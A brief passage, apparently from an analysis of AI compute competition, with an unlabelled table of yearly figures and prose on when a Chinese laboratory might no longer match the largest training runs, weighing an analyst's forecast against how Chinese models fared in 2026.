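| 0 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 320,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 1,280,000 | 800,000 |

For three years the laboratory can train a model as large as anyone's, no matter how many more chips the Americans have. In year 3 it can't, unless it accepts a much longer training run or finds a more efficient method. McGuire thought China might reach that point in 2027 or 2028 if the United States did not sell it many chips. His argument would fit the events of 2026, when Chinese models kept up despite the wider compute gap. It would be much harder to defend if Chinese models were still only a few months behind at the end of 2028, after two years without rented or smuggled American chips.
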